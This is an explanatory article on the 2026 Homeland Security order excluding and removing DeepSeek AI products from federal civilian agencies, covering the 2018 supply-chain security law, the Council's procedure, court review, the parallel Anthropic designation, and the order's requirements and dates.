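# The 2026 US order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies

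## DeepSeek and the October 2026 notice

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed that it had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, and to remove those already in use from their computer systems. The notice went online on October 19 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, on October 20. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, dated July 24, 2026, under a 2018 law on security risks in government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. DHS's reasons included the risk that sensitive government data could end up in China.

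### The company and its models

DeepSeek, in full Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., has its headquarters in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund, which uses machine learning to trade and paid for DeepSeek's early research. A US Senate bill against DeepSeek would cover its application and any successor from High-Flyer or an entity High-Flyer owns, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The DHS order calls DeepSeek "a foreign, privately-owned company". DHS bases its case on the access that Chinese law gives the authorities to a private company's computers, rather than on state ownership.

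Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, when it released R1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning model then on sale, at a much lower price. DeepSeek's free app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, and on January 27 the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. Governments began banning the app within weeks.

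By autumn 2026, DeepSeek's current models were the V4 family. On October 17 it added an update, V4.1-Flash ("Flash" is a common label for a smaller, cheaper AI model). Mullin's order is dated twelve weeks before this release, so the new model cannot have prompted it. Only the notice came a couple of days after the release, although Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, gave that timing for the ban itself. The order still covers V4.1-Flash because it applies to the products of a named company and its affiliates, whatever the version.

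### Two ways of using DeepSeek

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. How it replies depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Most American AI companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access. DeepSeek sells access too, but it also regularly publishes weights for anyone to download.

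The name DeepSeek thus covers two products. The hosted service runs on DeepSeek's own computers, and customers reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is a set of files that other people download and run on computers they choose.

A Treasury Department lawyer who wants a summary of a draft sanctions memo might paste it into DeepSeek's app. The lawyer must first create an account. According to the order, this step collects personally identifiable information and may also "digitally fingerprint users", which in practice means recognizing a device by its combination of settings. The app then sends the whole memo to DeepSeek's servers, which are in China, according to the order. Encryption protects the memo from eavesdroppers on the way, but not from DeepSeek, because the model has to work on the readable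 text. How long the unpublished memo stays on the servers depends on DeepSeek's practices and on Chinese law, neither of which the Treasury controls.

This could happen even if the lawyer had not chosen DeepSeek. A software company can build a document tool under its own brand and connect it to DeepSeek through the programming interface. The tool would send the memo to the same servers, and the lawyer might see no sign of this on the screen.

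On the other route, the Treasury's technical staff first download the weights from a public website. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up hundreds of gigabytes, and running it at a useful speed takes several high-end chips. (DeepSeek released much smaller models alongside R1, and an ordinary laptop can run the smallest.) The staff copy the files to a server in the department's own data center and load them into freely available software for running models. The lawyer types the same prompt into a page on the department's internal network, the prompt goes only to that server, and the server returns the summary.

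DeepSeek receives neither the memo nor the lawyer's name in that exchange, and it has no way of knowing that the installation exists. The model would keep working even if the staff disconnected the server from the internet. If they rent computers from an American cloud company instead of using their own, the memo leaves the building, but it goes to a firm bound by American law and its contract with the department.

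On this second route, the Treasury still gets the model itself from DeepSeek. An engineer can work out what an ordinary program will do by reading its code, but a language model's weights are only numbers, so staff have to learn how the model behaves mainly by testing it. They would still not know how it would behave in a situation they did not think to test. The files and the software around them could also contain a conventional security flaw.

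The order raises concerns about both data and the models themselves. The data concerns are about accounts and fingerprinting on what it calls "DeepSeek-hosted instances", and about servers in China. The order also says that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". An agency that runs the weights on its own machines avoids most of the data risk, but still faces any risk from the model itself.

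Downloaded models are also harder to find. A network administrator can look for traffic to DeepSeek's servers, but a model running on a local machine generates none. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

### The notice and the order

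The Federal Register comes out every working day and prints the official documents of the executive branch, sorted into presidential documents, rules, proposed rules and notices. Notices are the most varied category. The Federal Register (2026) for February 17 lists a Coast Guard rule on what ships pay for pilots on the Great Lakes and, under proposed rules, a request for information on the care of breeding dogs. Its notices include an Agriculture Department filing about collecting information and an item on meetings of a civil rights advisory committee in Tennessee. Even for routine documents like these, publication in the official edition gives the public legal notice and lets courts take judicial notice of them, which means accepting them without separate proof.

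The DeepSeek notice announces an action DHS had already taken. Its formal title, which Targeted News Service reproduces from a Congressional Research Service paper, begins "Notice of Order Regarding Exclusion and Removal of DeepSeek Products". Some other notices take legal effect themselves. For example, the president used a notice in the Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), to extend an emergency first declared in 2015.

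James H. Percival II, the general counsel of DHS, signed the notice. Mullin signed the order, which is printed as an appendix under the name Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. He sent a copy to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money and manage technology. The order requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them. By publishing the notice, DHS informed everyone else of these requirements, including companies that sell software to the government and had no other public source for the order's text.

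News coverage tended to treat the July order and the October notice as one event. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters story of October 19, opens by reporting that DHS "is ordering" the removal, and only later mentions "a July memo made public Monday" that advised agencies to monitor their network traffic. The memo is very probably the order itself, which contains the same advice. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the administration's "strong actions today" in the committee's October 19 statement, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). However, TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* placed the order in late July, and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reported that the order's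 cover was dated July 24 and that the notice was filed on October 19 and published on October 20.

The first two of those dates are 87 days apart. The gap has practical consequences because the order counts its deadlines from the day it was issued rather than the day the public could read it.

### Which agencies count as civilian

The order applies to the Federal Civilian Executive Branch (FCEB), which is the executive branch outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It includes the Treasury, State, Justice, Agriculture, Commerce and Veterans Affairs departments, along with independent bodies such as NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Social Security Administration. DHS, which issued the order, is also part of the FCEB and has to follow it. The term is standard in federal cybersecurity policy. For example, an executive order in the Federal Register (2025)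 calls for contract terms under which software suppliers would name their FCEB customers to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian networks.

The order's scope follows the division of powers in the 2018 law. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), DHS can issue such orders for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The order does not apply to Congress or the federal courts because they are not part of the executive branch. It also does not apply to state governments, although several states, including New York and Virginia, have issued their own bans on DeepSeek on government devices.

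The order also exempts civilian agencies' national security systems (those used for intelligence, military command and similar work) and their systems for a category of highly classified intelligence. The State Department, for example, has an intelligence bureau, and the FBI, which belongs to the Justice Department, is partly an intelligence agency. The order therefore covers a consular officer's office computer but may not cover a classified terminal elsewhere in the State Department.

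These exemptions may explain why accounts of the order's reach differ. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reports that the ban applies to "most" civilian agencies, and Gonzalez's *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (2026) refers to "most government systems". Moolenaar's committee described an order for all federal civilian agencies. The committee's description is closer to the text, which addresses civilian agencies as a group and makes exceptions by type of system. An agency can ask CISA for an exception, but the order applies to it by default.

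The order does not bind private companies or individuals. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that it governs the computer systems and purchases of federal civilian agencies and is not a general ban on DeepSeek in the United States. A bank in Ohio can go on running a DeepSeek model on its own servers, and a student can keep the app. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, also reported that the order does not affect personal use. The Treasury lawyer could therefore still ask DeepSeek for a recipe on a personal phone that has no connection to the department's systems. An American firm that has built a product with DeepSeek's technology may offer it to any private customer, but a civilian agency may not buy it without an exception.

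## The law behind the order

Mullin's power to issue the order comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Under the Act, three senior officials can each bar a technology supplier from purchases in their part of the executive branch and order agencies there to remove its products. They can do so only after an interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, has recommended the step and the supplier has had a chance to object.

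### From the Kaspersky directive to the 2018 Act

In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, told civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company best known for its antivirus programs. Antivirus software has to read almost every file on a computer, and it can send suspicious ones back to its maker for study. DHS feared that the Russian government could exploit this access with or without the company's help, and it cited Russian laws that could compel Kaspersky to assist the intelligence services. Agencies had 30 days to find the products and 60 days to plan their removal, which had to start after 90 days.

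Duke relied on a 2014 law that lets DHS issue binding instructions on how civilian agencies protect their systems. That December, Congress banned Kaspersky products across the whole federal government, and in August 2018 it passed another statute against equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Kaspersky challenged both the directive and the ban in court and lost. Congress and DHS were dealing with risky suppliers one at a time, using whatever legal authority was available. In its procedural rule, the Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) called the government's earlier efforts "ad hoc" and said they were the work of single agencies or small groups of agencies. The 2018 Act, which became law on December 21 of that year, created a standing procedure for use against any supplier.

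The procedure took years to come into use. The Act gave the Council one year to write an interim rule, but the Council did not publish one until September 2020, and the final rule followed in August 2021. Regulations that let contracting officers carry out the orders took effect in December 2023. That year Chris DeRusha, then the Council's chairman, told Federal News Network that the power to issue orders was a "big, weighty authority" because it could mean "ripping technology out of current environments". The first public order came almost two years later.

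### How the Council evaluates a supplier

An official from the Office of Management and Budget chairs the Council. The other members represent the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing; the Office of the Director of National Intelligence; and the Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce departments. Agencies within these departments, such as CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, also have seats.

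Any member can refer a supplier to the Council, and the head of any agency can request an evaluation in writing. The Council can also act on information from outside the government, including from private companies, if it finds the information credible. Some companies that commented on the interim rule worried that firms would submit false reports to sabotage competitors. The Council replied that it could check such reports against what investigators and intelligence agencies know, and it declined to add penalties for false information.

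The Act applies to "sources" and "covered articles". It uses "source" throughout but does not define it. The Federal Acquisition Security Council's rule defines a source as a non-federal supplier, or potential supplier, of products or services "at any tier". A company that sells only to a subcontractor can therefore be a source, even if it has never held a federal contract.

Congress defined a covered article in section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. The term includes information technology, including all types of cloud computing; telecommunications equipment and services; the processing of certain sensitive but unclassified government information; and any hardware, system, device, software or service with embedded information technology. One commenter asked the Council to exempt ordinary commercial products so that agencies would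 not lose access to the latest technology. The Council refused, reasoning that such products are everywhere and therefore often targeted.

The same section defines "supply chain risk" as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a covered article, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, in order to spy on or disrupt the article or the information it handles. A product that works perfectly can meet this definition if someone could use it to collect government data.

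To judge the risk, the Council weighs a list of factors, which is open-ended. Among them are:

- the access a product has to data and to other parts of a system;
- the setting in which people use it;
- ties between the supplier and a foreign government, including the laws of any country where the supplier operates and whether a US agency regards that country as an adversary;
- any transfer of data out of the United States;
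- the ability of the supplier or the government to reduce the risk;
- the reliability of the evidence.

DHS's stated reasons for the DeepSeek order match several of these factors, in particular that the servers are in China and that Chinese authorities can legally access private companies' computers.

The Act bars officials from issuing an order solely because foreigners own an otherwise qualified supplier, and the Council repeated this limit in its rule. The limit is narrow, since the Council may still count foreign laws, offices and personal ties against a company. The Council also rejected a proposal to consider foreign ties only when they involve countries that are not American allies.

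### The recommendation and the supplier's reply

If the Council finds the risk serious enough, it can recommend exclusion, removal or both. Exclusion alone would have had little effect on some uses of DeepSeek because the company gives away its app and many of its models, so an employee can download the app without buying anything. A removal order covers those downloads because it applies to products in an agency's systems, however they got there.

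The U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title requires the Council's recommendation to identify the supplier or product, state which agencies the order should cover, summarize the risk assessment and describe what agencies would have to do. The Council's own rule also requires the summary to include any significant contrary evidence.

The Council must also discuss the less intrusive measures it considered and explain why they were not reasonably available. A less intrusive measure for DeepSeek would have been to block the hosted service but let agencies run the open-weight models on their own computers. The Act does not require the Council to consider this or any other particular alternative. Two commenters asked for a formal finding that each order is the least intrusive option, but the Council did not change the text.

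The Council then sends the supplier a notice that must state the criteria it relied on and the information behind the recommendation, although it may leave out whatever would harm national security or law enforcement. The supplier has 30 days after receiving the notice to submit information and arguments in opposition. The Council may also describe steps that could lead it to withdraw the recommendation, but it is not required to.

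This notice may be the first the supplier hears of the matter. One commenter proposed that the Council tell companies as soon as it starts looking at them, and the Council answered that national security could be a reason not to. Another asked for hearings and discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's evidence. The Council answered that a notice, a written reply and a later court review provide due process, and that discovery would slow its response to serious threats.

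Officials must keep the notice confidential until an order has been issued and the supplier has been informed. If no order follows, the notice stays confidential, so the public cannot know how many companies the Council has examined and cleared.

CISA receives the supplier's reply and passes it to the Council and to the three officials who can issue orders. The Council may then withdraw its recommendation. If it does not, each official reviews the recommendation and the reply and decides whether to issue an order. Neither the Act nor the rule sets a deadline for the Council's evaluation or the officials' decisions.

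The official who issues an order must notify the supplier, the relevant committees and leaders of Congress, and CISA. The Council's rule makes publishing the order optional, so it allowed DHS to wait until October to publish the DeepSeek order.

Officials must review each order at least once a year, so the DeepSeek order must be reviewed by July 24, 2027. They can rescind or modify an order but cannot broaden it, so DHS would need a new order to cover anything outside the DeepSeek order's present scope.

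These powers expire on December 31, 2033. Congress originally set them to expire after five years, in December 2023, but extended the date in December 2022, according to the U.S. Code. The expiry clause has no provision for orders still in force on the last day, so unless Congress extends the Act or settles the point, it is uncertain whether agencies would have to keep obeying those orders.

### Who can issue which orders

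The Act divides the authority to issue orders among three officials, partly by agency and partly by type of computer system. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) can issue orders for the intelligence agencies and for systems across the government that handle sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that requires special permission beyond an ordinary security clearance. The Secretary of Defense can issue orders for the Defense Department and for all other national security systems across the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue orders for the civilian agencies' remaining systems and purchases.

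Mullin therefore had no power over the systems that the DeepSeek order exempts, and the exemptions do not mean that DHS considered DeepSeek safe on those systems. If someone had installed a DeepSeek model on a national security system at the Treasury, the Secretary of Defense would have the authority to order its removal.

All three officials receive the same recommendation, but they can reach different decisions. No single order covers the whole government, but three separate orders can have the same effect. If together they exclude a supplier or its products governmentwide, the head of GSA and the other officials who manage shared contracts must remove the supplier or its products from those contracts. The best known of these contracts are the Federal Supply Schedules, catalogs from which agencies across the government can order products at prices negotiated in advance. An order from Mullin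 alone does not trigger this duty, but GSA is a civilian agency and must follow his order in its own purchasing.

### Review in court

A supplier can challenge an order only in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), and must file a petition within 60 days of being notified of the order. Only the Supreme Court can review the court's decision. Companies cannot use bid protests, the usual way to challenge the loss of a federal contract, against an order or an agency's steps to carry it out.

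Under the U.S. Code, the court must hold an order unlawful if the official acted arbitrarily, violated the Constitution, went beyond the powers in the Act or skipped a required procedure, or if the order lacks "substantial support" in the evidence. These tests are close to the usual ones for decisions by federal agencies, under which judges ask whether an official had adequate grounds rather than whether they themselves would have made the same choice.

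The court bases its decision on a limited file called the administrative record. It contains the Council's recommendation and notice, the supplier's reply, the order, the notification to the supplier and whatever else the official relied on. Since the file closes when the official decides, a supplier that ignored the Council's notice would go to court with none of its own evidence in the record.

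The supplier receives the unclassified part of the record, apart from privileged or otherwise protected material. The government gives classified information, privileged law enforcement information and material from foreign intelligence surveillance only to the judges, who read it in private without the supplier or its lawyers present. The judges can uphold an order based on classified information alone, so a company could lose without ever learning what evidence decided the case. The judges must keep the secret material sealed, and the court returns the record to the government after the case ends.

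The Act required the Council to notify DeepSeek before the order and Mullin to notify it again when issuing the order. There is no public indication of whether DeepSeek received either notice, answered the Council or filed a petition. According to Bot Mutiny, the order followed a review of the Council's recommendation "and affiliated evidence". Bot Mutiny found no statement from DeepSeek in the Federal Register notice or in TechCrunch's report.

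If the Council gave DeepSeek its full 30 days, the company must have received the first notice by about June 24, a month before the order. If Mullin notified it on the day of the order, the company's 60 days to go to court ended on September 22, four weeks before DHS made the order public. DeepSeek might argue that it learned of the order only from the Federal Register. If the 60 days were counted from October 20, the deadline would be December 19.

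### The Acronis order

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order under the Act on September 15, 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The order applied to all products and services of Acronis and its affiliates. It combined exclusion and removal but covered only the intelligence agencies and contracts involving compartmented information systems, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. Switzerland is not an American adversary, and the Act does not limit orders to companies from adversary countries.

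Three days after the Acronis order, GSA told companies with Federal Supply Schedule contracts that it would apply the order to those contracts too. GSA did not have to do this, because only one of the three officials had issued an order. The Covington lawyers noted that the Council's rule does not prohibit an agency from adopting an order addressed to others, and suggested that more agencies might do so. An order for one part of the government can therefore affect suppliers to the rest, even if the other two officials never act.

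The DeepSeek order may be the first that DHS has issued under the Act. No official had published an order before the Acronis case in September 2025, and the DeepSeek order's number, #2026-01, suggests that it was the first of its year. Any earlier public order from DHS would therefore probably date from late 2025. Officials can also keep orders secret, so DHS may have issued an earlier one without publishing it.

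### The separate power used against Anthropic

Many Americans first heard the term "supply chain risk" in a different dispute, between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It then asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. On February 27, 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

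The Pentagon relied on two other laws instead of going through the Council, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) sets out. One was section 4713, which Congress passed together with the Council's procedure in 2018. It lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases. The table compares section 4713 with section 1323, the basis of the DeepSeek order.

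| | Section 1323 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Used against | Acronis, DeepSeek | Anthropic |
| Who recommends | The Council | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the DNI | The head of the agency |
| What it covers | Purchases and products already in use, across many agencies | One purchase or a class of purchases by the agency |
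| Less intrusive measures | The Council discusses those it considered | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
| Supplier's reply | Within 30 days of the Council's notice | Within 30 days of the agency's notice, but the agency can act first if the matter is urgent |
| Court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under the urgent procedure, an agency can exclude a supplier first and hear its objections afterward if the agency head finds that national security requires immediate action. Section 1323 has no such procedure. The dates in the Anthropic case suggest that the Pentagon used the urgent procedure. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon made its written determination on March 3, four days after Hegseth's announcement, and that the company did not receive it until March 19.

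The Pentagon's other basis was section 3252 of title 10, an older statute about suppliers for the military's national security systems. It defines supply chain risk as something an "adversary" might do, which is narrower than the "any person" in section 4713. Challenges to this statute do not have to go to the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in a federal district court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit.

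Anthropic won in California, where the judge in March temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the president's directive. On August 27 she struck down the designation for good, along with Hegseth's instruction that other defense contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service, she found that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech and due process rights and the law on how agencies make decisions. The Pentagon then told the D.C. Circuit that this ruling did not help Anthropic there. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's argument that the two designations are "distinct agency actions".

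On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that Hegseth had to look for a less intrusive measure, and that a department unhappy with a model could simply not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

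The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, but it may not enforce the broader instruction that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters for DeepSeek, even though the Pentagon used a different power against Anthropic. Section 1323 uses section 4713's definition of supply chain risk, and the same court would hear any challenge from DeepSeek. The majority upheld a designation based on a reasonable fear of what a supplier might do to its product. By that reasoning, DHS would probably not have to prove that DeepSeek has ever passed an American official's data to the Chinese government. It would need evidence that the risk is real, and the order's points about servers and Chinese law are meant to provide it.

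A challenge from DeepSeek would also differ from Anthropic's, whose free speech argument succeeded in California. That argument grew out of a public quarrel with the Pentagon over how the military should use AI, and DeepSeek has had no comparable quarrel with DHS. DeepSeek could still argue that the Council skipped a step, such as sending the notice or discussing less intrusive measures. The court can strike down an order on that ground even if the security concerns are sound.

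The D.C. Circuit's reading may not last. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. If the full court rehears the case and adopts a narrower definition, DHS would have to defend its orders under that definition too.

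## What the order requires of agencies

The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have. It also sets up a procedure for exceptions, recommends precautions until removal is complete, and calls for a yearly review. Mullin signed the order, and Percival signed the notice that made its terms public.

### Exclusion from purchases

The ban on buying took effect "immediately after issuance of this Order", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. DeepSeek's app and weights are free, so the ban mostly concerns paid access through the programming interface, which DeepSeek bills by the amount of text processed.

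Mullin extended the ban to agency-approved product lists, service provider equipment lists and e-commerce markets. An approved product list catalogs technology that an agency's specialists have already checked, so that each office does not have to. If a DeepSeek product stayed on such a list, it would look as if staff could still order it. Service provider equipment lists presumably record what contractors use when they run systems for an agency. E-commerce markets are online stores such as GSA Advantage, where federal employees can place small orders, often with a government charge card and without a contracting officer. An employee could easily buy a cheap software subscription this way without anyone asking which model it used.

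According to Bot Mutiny, the purchase ban names DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the removal duty also names third-party products built with DeepSeek technology. This difference in wording probably matters little in practice, because an agency that bought such a third-party product would have to remove it at once.

### Removal from agency systems

Agencies had to remove the products "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception". Woollacott (2026) reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that this includes versions installed before the ban. An agency with six months left on a subscription therefore cannot wait for it to expire before removing the product.

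The order requires removal "immediately" but sets no final date. Mullin evidently did not expect every product to be gone the same day, because he included advice for "the period between the issuance of this order and full removal". It is therefore hard to tell when an agency that is still searching its systems has broken the order. The Kaspersky directive set a deadline for each stage, so DHS could check progress. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes mentions a duty to report when the work is finished.

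EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* points out that the practical work falls to the agencies. At the Treasury, the hosted service would be the easiest part to deal with. Network staff can block DeepSeek's internet addresses, delete the app from department phones and close any accounts that employees opened for work. This stops new data from leaving but does not recover text that employees have already pasted into the app, such as a memo.

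Downloaded models are harder to find. The files are usually large and have recognizable names, so a scan of the department's servers should find most of them. The scan could miss a renamed copy, a version that staff have retrained or a file in an old backup.

Tools from other companies are harder still to check. If a supplier's document tool passes prompts to a DeepSeek model, the model runs on computers the Treasury cannot scan. The department would have to ask the supplier which models the tool uses and rely on the answer.

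Some agencies had less to do because they had already blocked DeepSeek. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, noted that agencies had used their own discretion to block models like DeepSeek, and that the Commerce Department had confirmed doing so in 2025. Under the order, those agencies can no longer choose to unblock it. The order also covers downloaded models and suppliers' tools, which a block on DeepSeek's website would not stop.

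The order includes no estimate of what removal will cost, according to EconoTimes. Deleting an app costs almost nothing, but replacing a model inside a working system can take weeks of staff time. Staff have to choose a substitute, then rewrite the prompts and test the system again, because two models rarely respond to the same instructions in the same way. An agency that ran DeepSeek's free weights might also have to start paying for a model. Mullin's order cannot fund any of this work, because only Congress can provide the money.

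### Exceptions

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing and give a "compelling justification". The order's two examples are considerations of national interest and the effect of removal on the agency's ability to carry out mission-critical functions. The agency must also describe any other measures it would take to reduce the risk. CISA reviews the request and approves or rejects it in writing.

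This procedure closely follows the Council's 2021 rule, which applies to all orders under the Act. Under the rule, an agency can ask for relief from all or part of an order, or for extra time until compliance is practicable. Extra time would suit an office that accepts the ban but cannot replace a system immediately. Agencies send requests to the official who issued the order, in this case Mullin, whose order assigns the work to CISA.

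Testing laboratories probably have the best case for an exception. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two evaluations of DeepSeek models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written audit of the order. NIST has to run a model to test it, and its ordinary computers are civilian systems, so further tests there would seem to require an exception. NIST could argue that the government needs to examine Chinese models to know how dangerous they are, and it could offer to keep them on machines with no outside connection. CISA's analysts would have a similar case if they wanted to take apart DeepSeek's iPhone app to look for security flaws.

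An office that uses DeepSeek only because it is cheap and convenient would have a much weaker case. The Treasury lawyer's memo is important, but many other models can summarize it.

It is less clear what an agency may do while it waits for CISA's answer. The order tells agencies to remove a product or seek an exception, so a product can probably stay in place while CISA considers a request. Otherwise an agency would have to remove the system it was asking to keep. Bot Mutiny's account gives no deadline for CISA's reply, so a slow decision could leave DeepSeek running for months. If CISA refused, the agency would presumably have to remove the product at once.

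Agencies had to apply "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". Sixty days from July 24 was Tuesday, September 22, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. EconoTimes also reported that the window had closed by publication. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. Counting from publication would move the deadline to December 19, but the text refers to issuance, and the duties began in July.

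Johnson instead wrote that agencies "must submit their request 60 days in advance", which would let an agency apply at any time up to 60 days before it needed the exception. The order's wording does not support this, and The Stochastic Parrot also noted the mistake.

The closed application window matters most for products that agencies did not know about. Suppose the Treasury discovers in November that a tool it has used for a year runs on a DeepSeek model. Read literally, the order leaves the department no time to apply and requires it to remove the tool. The department could ask DHS to modify the order, which the Act allows, but this would be a larger step than a routine request to CISA.

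There is no public count of exceptions. EconoTimes found nothing in the published documents to show whether any agency had applied for one. DeepSeek's models could therefore be gone from civilian agencies or still running in several with CISA's permission.

### Precautions until removal is complete

Mullin wrote that until a product is removed, agencies "are encouraged" to monitor the traffic entering and leaving their networks, keep more detailed logs on the affected systems, tighten controls on the unauthorized transfer of data out of a system, and flag unusual activity.

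A network administrator at the Treasury might set up an alert for any connection to DeepSeek's servers. More detailed logs would record which computer made the connection, when, and how much data it sent. Exfiltration controls could stop an employee from uploading a document marked as sensitive. If a server that normally handles only internal requests started contacting an address abroad, that might trigger an alert for unusual activity.

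These measures are best suited to the hosted service. When an employee uses a supplier's tool, the department sees only a connection to the supplier, even if the supplier forwards the prompt to DeepSeek. On a server running downloaded weights, monitoring would be useful mainly if the files contained malware that tried to send data out.

None of these precautions is mandatory. DHS could have required them under the 2014 law it used against Kaspersky. The DeepSeek order instead rests on the 2018 Act, which deals with excluding and removing products, and this may be why Mullin only recommended them. An agency that was slow to remove DeepSeek could therefore leave its networks unmonitored in the meantime without breaking the order.

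Johnson described the advice as protection against the possibility that DeepSeek had already compromised agency networks. In the passage he quotes, Mullin addresses the period until removal and does not tell agencies to find out what employees had sent to DeepSeek before July. Existing network logs might help, since they can show who connected to the service and how much they uploaded. They would not normally show the text, because the connection is encrypted.

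### Yearly review

The Secretary of Homeland Security must review the order within one year and then annually. EconoTimes notes that the order does not specify a date for the review. The Secretary could consider, for example, whether DeepSeek has moved its servers out of China or whether new tests have changed the government's view of the models. The review does not have to lead to any change.

### The June and July dates

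Reports differ on when Mullin acted. Johnson wrote that the notice includes a letter from Mullin ordering the exclusion on June 26. The signed order in the notice's appendix gives July 24 as its "Original Release Date", and EconoTimes noted that the public text contains no explanation for the difference. Bot Mutiny and The Stochastic Parrot also give July 24, and Nagle (2026) places the order in July in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*.

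Both dates could be right. Mullin might have signed a letter on June 26 that DHS sent to agencies four weeks later, which would fit the word "release". Or Johnson may have made a mistake. His article went online less than three hours after DHS filed the notice, and it contains the error about the deadline for exceptions. The Council probably did not first notify DeepSeek on June 26, because the company's 30 days to reply would then have run until July 26, two days after the order.

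The difference affects every deadline that runs from issuance, as the table shows.

| | Issued July 24 | Issued June 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date for the Council's notice to DeepSeek, allowing 30 days for a reply | June 24, 2026 | May 27, 2026 |
| Last day for agencies to request an exception | September 22, 2026 | August 25, 2026 |
| Time from issuance to the filing of the notice | 87 days | 115 days |
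| First yearly review due by | July 24, 2027 | June 26, 2027 |

July 24 is the better-supported date because it is printed on the order. An agency that received the order that day would also have had little reason to start its 60-day count earlier.

### The delay in publication

DHS filed the notice with the Office of the Federal Register at 8:45 a.m. on October 19, according to The Stochastic Parrot. By then the order had been in force for 87 days.

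The law did not require DHS to publish the order sooner. The Act does not require officials to notify the public, and the Council's rule makes publication optional. But if DHS informed DeepSeek in late July, it could have published the order then without breaching confidentiality.

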